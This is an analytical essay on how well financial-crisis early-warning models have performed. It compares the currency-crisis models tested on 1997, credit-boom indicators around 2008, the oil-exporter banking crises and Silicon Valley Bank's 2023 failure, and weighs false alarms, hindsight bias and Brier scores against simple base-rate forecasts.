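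This record rests on few cases, which makes it less impressive. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) reports that the study covers 22 bubbles in ten countries and that the articles end in 2013. The estimate for 2026 depends on extending the index well beyond the archive used to build it. If the researchers found the 40 to 50 percent threshold by looking at the same 22 bubbles, its perfect record is not an out-of-sample result.

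Hindsight could affect the scores too. A language model that rates an article from 1999 has probably trained on accounts of the crash that followed, and may therefore rate the article's warnings as more serious. The 2026 estimate can't contain this hindsight, since nobody knows the outcome yet. But if hindsight raised the scores before past crashes, a high score today is weaker evidence of a coming crash than it appears from the historical record.

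Even a correct bubble warning would not forecast a banking crisis. American technology shares collapsed after March 2000, but Laeven and Valencia record no American banking crisis between those that began in 1988 and 2007. Greenwood and colleagues found that soaring share prices are much more dangerous when business debt is also growing fast. To turn the index into a crisis probability, a forecaster would also need to know how much of the AI boom was funded by company debt, and how much of that debt banks held.

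## How the models did on later crises

The bubble index's estimate for AI stocks was published before anyone knew the outcome, which gives it an advantage over most of the results described so far. Most tests of crisis models are done after a crisis, when an economist gives a model only the data from before it and checks whether the model would have signaled a crisis.

A rerun of a model on a past crisis is weaker evidence than a published forecast, because the economist already knows which crisis to test and has usually read about what caused it. The weakest of the three is a fit made afterwards, in which researchers search old data for anything that separates the countries that suffered from those that didn't. Davis and Karim (2020) make a similar distinction in *Early Warning Systems for Banking Crises* between models that explain past crises and models that warn of new ones.

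### The Asian crisis of 1997

In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested three models of currency crises that economists had proposed before 1997. They estimated the models on data from before that year and compared the forecasts with what happened.

The first was Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's system of threshold signals. Berg and Pattillo set its thresholds using data up to April 1995, the last month whose outcome a forecaster would have known in April 1997. They then combined the indicators into one probability of a crisis for each of 23 countries in each month from May 1995 to December 1996. The results below are for an alarm at any probability above 25 percent.

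| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 | 83 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 | 377 |
| Total | 122 | 338 | 460 |

The model gave an alarm in 25 percent of pre-crisis months. Only 37 percent of its alarms were correct, compared with 27 percent expected from random alarms. Raising the threshold to 50 percent left six alarms, five of them correct, but the model then missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months.

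Berg and Pattillo calculated that uninformative alarms would have done this well only about 1 percent of the time. But their calculation treats all 460 monthly forecasts as independent, although each country supplied 20 of them and its readings changed slowly. The 122 pre-crisis months could come from as few as seven crises, so the evidence is much weaker than the 1 percent figure implies.

The model also ranked the 23 countries by risk. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.54 with how badly their currencies were hit in 1997, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. That is respectable, but the model underrated the risk in two of the three worst-hit countries. Thailand, where the crisis began and was most severe, came 16th, and Indonesia, the third worst hit, came 18th. The model's top two were the Philippines and Brazil, which were eighth and ninth in actual severity. Brazil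 did give up its exchange-rate peg in January 1999, but that was a month too late for even the last of the 1996 alarms to count as correct.

Berg and Pattillo added two measures that economists already considered important before 1997, the current account balance and the level of the money supply relative to reserves. This raised the correlation to 0.60 and moved Thailand up to seventh, but precision rose only to 40 percent. They acknowledge that choosing new variables after the crisis makes the test less strict.

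Jason Furman and Joseph Stiglitz had a different objection to the system. Its thresholds are based on each country's own history, so a small change can set off a signal in a very stable country, as much of Asia had been. Berg and Pattillo answered that it may be reasonable to compare a country with its own past, just as a doctor may ask whether a patient has lost weight and not only check the patient against a standard chart. They also found that the system did not usually predict too many crises in stable countries.

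The other two models did no better than guessing. Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose built one of them on annual data from more than 100 developing countries. They counted a currency as having crashed only if it lost at least 25 percent of its value over a year, and the Asian currencies fell so late in 1997 that the annual figures showed no crash in the region. Berg and Pattillo therefore compared the forecasts with the size of each currency's fall, and found no statistically significant relationship.

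Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco designed the third model to explain which countries suffered after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. It accounted for 69 percent of the variation among 20 countries in that episode, but it had seven coefficients, or fewer than three countries for each. When Berg and Pattillo applied the model to 1997, even the best version accounted for only 5 percent of the variation.

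Tornell then made apparently small changes to the model and reported that the new version, estimated on the 1994 crisis alone, predicted the 1997 crisis well. But Tornell made those changes after seeing the 1997 crisis, and the new version performed poorly when two other economists tested it on the crises of 1998. Berg and Pattillo had reason to be confident that future papers would produce models that fit past crises.

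Forecasters without models did not do well either. Moody's, the credit rating agency, gave no sign of concern about the crisis countries until February 1997, when it put Thailand on a negative outlook. It did not start downgrading the others until the middle of the year. Research found that currency traders' expectations did not help predict crises.

### Models in use at the IMF

IMF staff began tracking several models of currency crises in 1999, which gave them a record of forecasts made before the outcomes were known. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2004), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, describe the results as mixed. One of the two models with a long forecast horizon did well compared with guessing, credit ratings and private analysts' scores for currency risk. The evidence on the other was unclear. Two short-horizon models from private firms generally performed poorly.

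These results are better evidence than any rerun, and they favour statistical models over expert opinion, at least for currency crises. But only one of the four models did clearly well, so the existence of a model is little evidence that it works. The private firms had an incentive to make theirs work, because investors could have made a lot of money from a reliable warning a few weeks before a devaluation.

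### When a crisis comes and where

Sachs, Tornell and Velasco's model is meant to rank countries by how badly they would suffer if investors panicked, not to predict when a crisis would come. The signals system is meant to do both.

Suppose a wave of crises hits 12 of 40 countries in one unpredictable year of each decade. A forecaster who knew which 12 were vulnerable, but not when the wave would come, could give each of them only a 10 percent chance of a crisis in any year. A forecaster who knew the year, but not which countries were vulnerable, could give each of the 40 a 30 percent chance in that year and zero in the other nine.

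The first forecaster would help a government decide whether to build up reserves, or a lender choose between countries. The second would help an international fund that needs enough money for a bad year. A test that covers only one crisis year measures only the first forecaster's skill, because every country in it faces the same global conditions.

Some theories of currency crises imply that forecasters can identify vulnerable countries but can't predict when a crisis will start. In these theories, as with self-fulfilling bank runs, the date depends on when investors lose confidence.

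### What officials published before 2008

By the mid-2000s, more than 50 central banks were publishing regular reports on threats to financial stability. Davis and Karim's *Could Early Warning Systems Have Helped to Predict the Sub Prime Crisis?* reviews the main conclusions of four such reports from the spring and early summer of 2007. These forecasts were published a few months before the crisis began, unlike the results of models rerun afterward.

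| Institution | Overall judgement | Risks it identified |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | Strong foundations, with effects that "may also be contained" | Losses on risky American mortgages spreading to securities based on them |
| European Central Bank | Significant trouble unlikely, but a sudden loss of market liquidity becoming more of a danger | Some European institutions' exposure to those mortgages |
| Bank of England | The British system "remains highly resilient" | Banks left holding loans they could not resell |
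| Bank for International Settlements | Many economic indicators far from normal, and perhaps unsustainable | Overpriced assets, careless lending and markets drying up |

All four identified parts of the coming crisis, and the Bank for International Settlements even discussed the possible need to close failing banks. None of the summaries mentioned the off-balance-sheet vehicles through which banks had funded many of their mortgage securities. None of the four foresaw that banks would stop lending to one another or that the crisis would cause a deep recession.

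Nobody can calculate a true positive rate for reports like these, because they contain no probabilities or dates for a crisis. Economists who list many risks and expect them all to be manageable will have written something correct whatever happens. A finance minister who asked whether to prepare for a banking crisis soon would have got the wrong answer from three of the four reports and a general warning from the fourth.

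The G20 governments responded in November 2008 by asking the IMF for new early warning exercises. According to the IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010), the exercises cover mainly unlikely but severe events, how to recognize that one is developing, and what policies it would require. This is a sensible way to prepare, but a warning that an unlikely event might happen isn't wrong if the event doesn't happen, so no one will be able to score the exercises for accuracy.

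### Would credit and property prices have given a warning?

Models tested after the fact make the 2008 crisis look more predictable than the official reports did. In 2002, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe identified the credit-to-GDP gap as the best single indicator of banking crises, followed by asset prices. According to Pietrzak's summary, a 2009 study by Borio and Mathias Drehmann found that a combination of credit relative to GDP, property prices and share prices would have foreshadowed the global financial crisis in data they had not used to set the thresholds. Beutel and colleagues' regression, trained only on earlier crises, gave warnings in three-fourths of the pre-crisis quarters around 2008.

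Greenwood and colleagues estimate that the chance of an American crisis within three years was already 31 percent in 2002 and had risen to 51 percent by 2006. These figures are based on both conditions in the United States and the share of other countries in the red zone. They are less like a real forecast than the other results in this group, because the economists fitted the model to data that included the 2008 crisis.

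Davis and Karim built a logistic regression and a decision tree on data from 1979 to 1999, then applied them to the United States and Britain from 2000 to 2007. They report that not all their approaches succeeded, and argue for using several together.

The design of those two models made success unlikely. Their 12 predictors included credit growth, inflation and foreign exchange reserves, but not house or share prices. The full dataset ran to 2003, and 65 of its 72 crises were in emerging markets, where high inflation and foreign currency shortages are more common causes of trouble. A model trained mainly on those crises could easily miss a property boom in a rich country.

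### Which countries suffered in 2008

In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) looked for figures from 2006 or earlier that could explain why some of 107 countries suffered more than others. They considered this easier than forecasting because they already knew that a crisis had occurred and when.

Rose and Spiegel measured how severely the 2008 crisis hit each country by combining that year's changes in its GDP, share prices, exchange rate and credit rating. The ranking was plausible, with Iceland and Estonia hit much harder than China. But of more than 60 possible causes, only a steep earlier rise in share prices was reliably linked to severity, while house prices and the quality of bank regulation were not. Because they had failed to explain even a known crisis, they doubted that anyone could build a model to forecast the next one.

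They considered three explanations. The causes might have differed between countries, though that is hard to believe because the crisis hit them at nearly the same time. A single worldwide shock might have struck countries regardless of their weaknesses. Or the crisis might have spread from the United States through links that their model left out.

Frankel and Saravelos (2011), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. To avoid choosing indicators that suited the latest crisis, they first counted how often each indicator had been statistically significant in 83 earlier studies.

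| Indicator | Studies in which it was significant |
|---|---|
| Foreign exchange reserves | 50 |
| Real exchange rate | 48 |
| GDP growth or level | 25 |
| Credit growth | 22 |
| Current account | 22 |
| Share prices | 13 |
| Terms of trade | 9 |

They then tested the leading indicators on 2008 and 2009. Countries with more reserves in 2007 suffered less on most of six measures, which included output, share prices and the need for an IMF loan. Currencies that had recently risen a lot, adjusted for inflation, were also more likely to fall.

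The disagreement is partly about dates. Rose and Spiegel measured severity over calendar years, but the crisis became severe only in September 2008, and output and markets continued to fall in early 2009. If a country's currency rose until August and then collapsed, the annual figure combines the rise and the fall. Frankel and Saravelos used the period from late 2008 to early 2009, and think this choice of period is the most likely reason they found clearer results.

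Their argument is persuasive, but *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2010) still found no consistently strong effect of reserves. It added data for 2009 and tested nine causes that other economists had proposed, using seven measures of severity and six groups of countries. Countries with current account surpluses did better, and countries with fast growth in bank credit or looser credit regulation did worse, though these results varied somewhat with the measure and the sample.

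One of Frankel and Saravelos's six measures, IMF lending, also favors reserves as a predictor. The IMF lends mainly to countries that are short of foreign currency, so low reserves predict IMF loans almost by definition. Reserves could not have warned of the original crisis, because the United States borrows in its own currency and needs few of them. Frankel and Saravelos say that they studied the countries the crisis spread to, not where it began.

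None of these three studies produced alarms, so we can't calculate their rates of misses or false alarms. All three fitted their models after the fact, though Frankel and Saravelos came closer to a real test by choosing their indicators from older research.

Rose and Spiegel's failure to explain which countries suffered is also compatible with Greenwood and colleagues' success in predicting crises. When credit is booming in much of the world at once, the boom is more useful for predicting when a crisis will come than where, so in this case the timing may have been easier to predict than the location. Greenwood and colleagues' model gave Germany a high probability of crisis in 2007 because of booms elsewhere, an effect that a comparison of countries in a single year would miss.

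### Alarms since 2012

The red-zone alarms in Greenwood and colleagues' study end in 2012, so they include no forecasts for the years since it was published. The credit-to-GDP gap has a public record because the Bank for International Settlements has regularly published it for many countries.

In September 2016 the Bank for International Settlements put China's credit-to-GDP gap at about 30 percentage points, three times the level it treats as a sign of high risk. Canada's gap was about 12 points. Laeven and Valencia record no banking crisis in either country between then and the end of 2025, so both were false alarms at the usual three-year horizon.

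Two false alarms are weak evidence against the indicator. If each alarm independently had a 40 percent chance of being right, both would still be wrong 36 percent of the time. In Canada, the authorities repeatedly tightened mortgage rules, so the alarm may have been correct about a danger that policy then reduced. In China, the state controls the largest banks and can make them keep lending to troubled borrowers. Losses could then appear as years of weak growth, without the closures and rescues that would put a crisis on Laeven and Valencia's list.

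The credit gap seems to be a poor guide to timing. China's gap had been large for several years before 2016, and a government that restrained lending throughout would have given up a lot of growth without knowing whether it had prevented a crisis.

### Crises that began with falling export prices

Most crises after 2012 occurred in countries that the best-known warning models leave out. None of the 13 crises that Laeven and Valencia added in 2026 was in the 18 rich countries of the Macrohistory Database. At least six were in oil exporters: Kazakhstan, Angola, Azerbaijan, Chad, Equatorial Guinea and the Republic of the Congo.

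Oil prices fell by more than half between the middle of 2014 and early 2015. Companies and governments that depended on oil could no longer pay their debts, which caused losses at banks. Laeven and Valencia say that most of the new episodes began with a shock outside the financial system, unlike the 2008 crisis, which began inside it.

A credit-boom model might predict some of these crises, because high oil prices encourage lending as well as spending. But the immediate cause was a fall in export prices, and forecasters had little reason from earlier research to watch for one. Only nine of the 83 studies in Frankel and Saravelos's review found the terms of trade (export prices relative to import prices) to be a significant predictor, though many had not tested it. In Berg and Pattillo's data on currency crises, the chance of a crisis was 1 percentage point higher after a signal from the terms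 of trade.

After the oil price had collapsed, a forecaster could have listed the countries most at risk. The list would have come too late for Kazakhstan, whose crisis Laeven and Valencia date to 2014, but two or three years before the crisis in the Republic of the Congo. It would also have included many false alarms, because other large oil exporters, including Saudi Arabia, Norway and Nigeria, are not among the new episodes.

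Until 2026, correct warnings of crises in Angola, Azerbaijan, Chad and Equatorial Guinea would have counted as false alarms, because the previous edition of Laeven and Valencia's database did not list those crises.

The other new episodes had various causes. Lebanon's banks had placed much of their depositors' money with a central bank and government that could not repay it. Sri Lanka's borderline case in 2023 came a year after its government defaulted. In both countries, public finances were a better warning sign than business or household debt.

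### The pandemic and March 2023

Laeven and Valencia found no wave of systemic banking crises during the pandemic, even though it caused the deepest worldwide recession since the Second World War. They credit stronger banks, government support and supervisors' willingness to apply the rules flexibly. A forecaster who knew only the depth of the recession would have expected many banks to fail.

Some indicators gave false alarms. In early 2020, the Federal Reserve researchers' text model put the chance of an American financial crisis at nearly 50 percent. Debt jumped relative to GDP in many countries, partly because GDP had collapsed and partly because companies borrowed to survive. Share prices recovered quickly in several of those countries. A rule based on rising debt ratios and rising share prices could wrongly signal a speculative boom under those conditions.

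When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American private debt had been falling relative to GDP since its pandemic peak, so a model based on credit booms would probably not have predicted a crisis. That result would be correct by Laeven and Valencia's list, which doesn't count the episode as a crisis, but a miss by Jamilov and colleagues' list, which does.

Other figures showed the bank's weakness. At the end of February, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits, reported that the country's banks had about $620 billion in unrealized losses on their securities. The report came out only nine days before the withdrawals, and the total was not a forecast of a run, since most banks with such losses survived.

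In 2022 the Federal Reserve stress-tested large banks against a deep recession in which short-term interest rates stayed near zero. Silicon Valley Bank was not among them, and even if it had been, the test would not have shown how much it stood to lose when rates rose.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

A model is useful only if it beats a forecast that requires no model. The simplest such forecast gives every country the base rate of crises. One way to compare the two is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a crisis and 0 for none. Lower scores are better.

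In Berg and Pattillo's test, a forecast of 27 percent for every country and month would have scored 0.195, where lower is better. A forecaster who used the signals system's alarms, and somehow knew in advance how often each would be right, would have forecast 37 percent after an alarm and 24 percent otherwise. Even with that advance knowledge, those forecasts would have scored 0.192, an improvement of little more than 1 percent.

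The same calculation for the business red zone gives an improvement of about 7 percent over its base rate. That is much better, but it comes from the data Greenwood and colleagues used to set the cutoffs. The improvement is still small because most country-years have no alarm, and for those the model's forecast is close to the base rate. The Brier score may undervalue such a model because it doesn't reflect how much more harm a missed crisis can do than a false alarm.

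Professional economists have a poor record of predicting recessions. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The average private forecast had predicted only five of them by April of the year before. Economists at investment banks did no better when the 2008 crisis spread to emerging markets. GlobalCapital's *What's in a forecast?* reports that in the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers had failed, the research team at Renaissance Capital in Moscow still expected Russia's economy to grow by 6 percent in 2009, but it shrank by nearly 8 percent.

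Comparing crisis models with economists' growth forecasts makes the models look better than they are, because economists usually publish the growth rate they consider most likely. An economist who sees a 30 percent chance of a recession will still forecast growth, and will be right most of the time. A crisis model that gave an alarm only when a crisis was more likely than not would also have missed nearly every crisis, as the signals system did when its threshold was 50 percent. Users of economic forecasts would learn more about the risk of a bad outcome by asking for its probability, since a single predicted growth rate will rarely reveal it.

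### Which kinds of crisis the models foresaw

The record differs a great deal between types of crisis.

| Type of crisis | Best result | Warning time | False alarms | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency crises, 1997–98 | Alarms in 25% of pre-crisis months | Up to two years | 63% of alarms | Rerun |
| Banking crises after credit booms, including 2008 | Business red zone caught 40% of crises | Up to three years | 55% of alarms | Rerun, with cutoffs set on the same data |
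| Slumps that spread from abroad, 2008–09 | Countries with low reserves suffered more | About a year, with no indication of when | Not measured | Fit made afterwards |
| Banking crises after export prices fell, 2014–18 | None tested | None to about three years, once prices had fallen | Probably many | None |
| Runs on particular banks, March 2023 | Losses visible in bank data | Months at most | Probably many | Figures published beforehand, but no forecast |

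The evidence for predictability is strongest for banking crises that follow credit booms. Several teams found this pattern using different methods, and Borio and Lowe had published the main indicators before 2008. But nearly all of this evidence comes from tests run on past crises after the fact, and the recent credit warnings for China and Canada were false alarms.

Currency crises are the only type for which economists have scored several models while the models were in use. One of the four models clearly beat guessing. Nearly half of the episodes added in 2026 were crises in oil exporters, and predicting those would have required predicting the oil price first.
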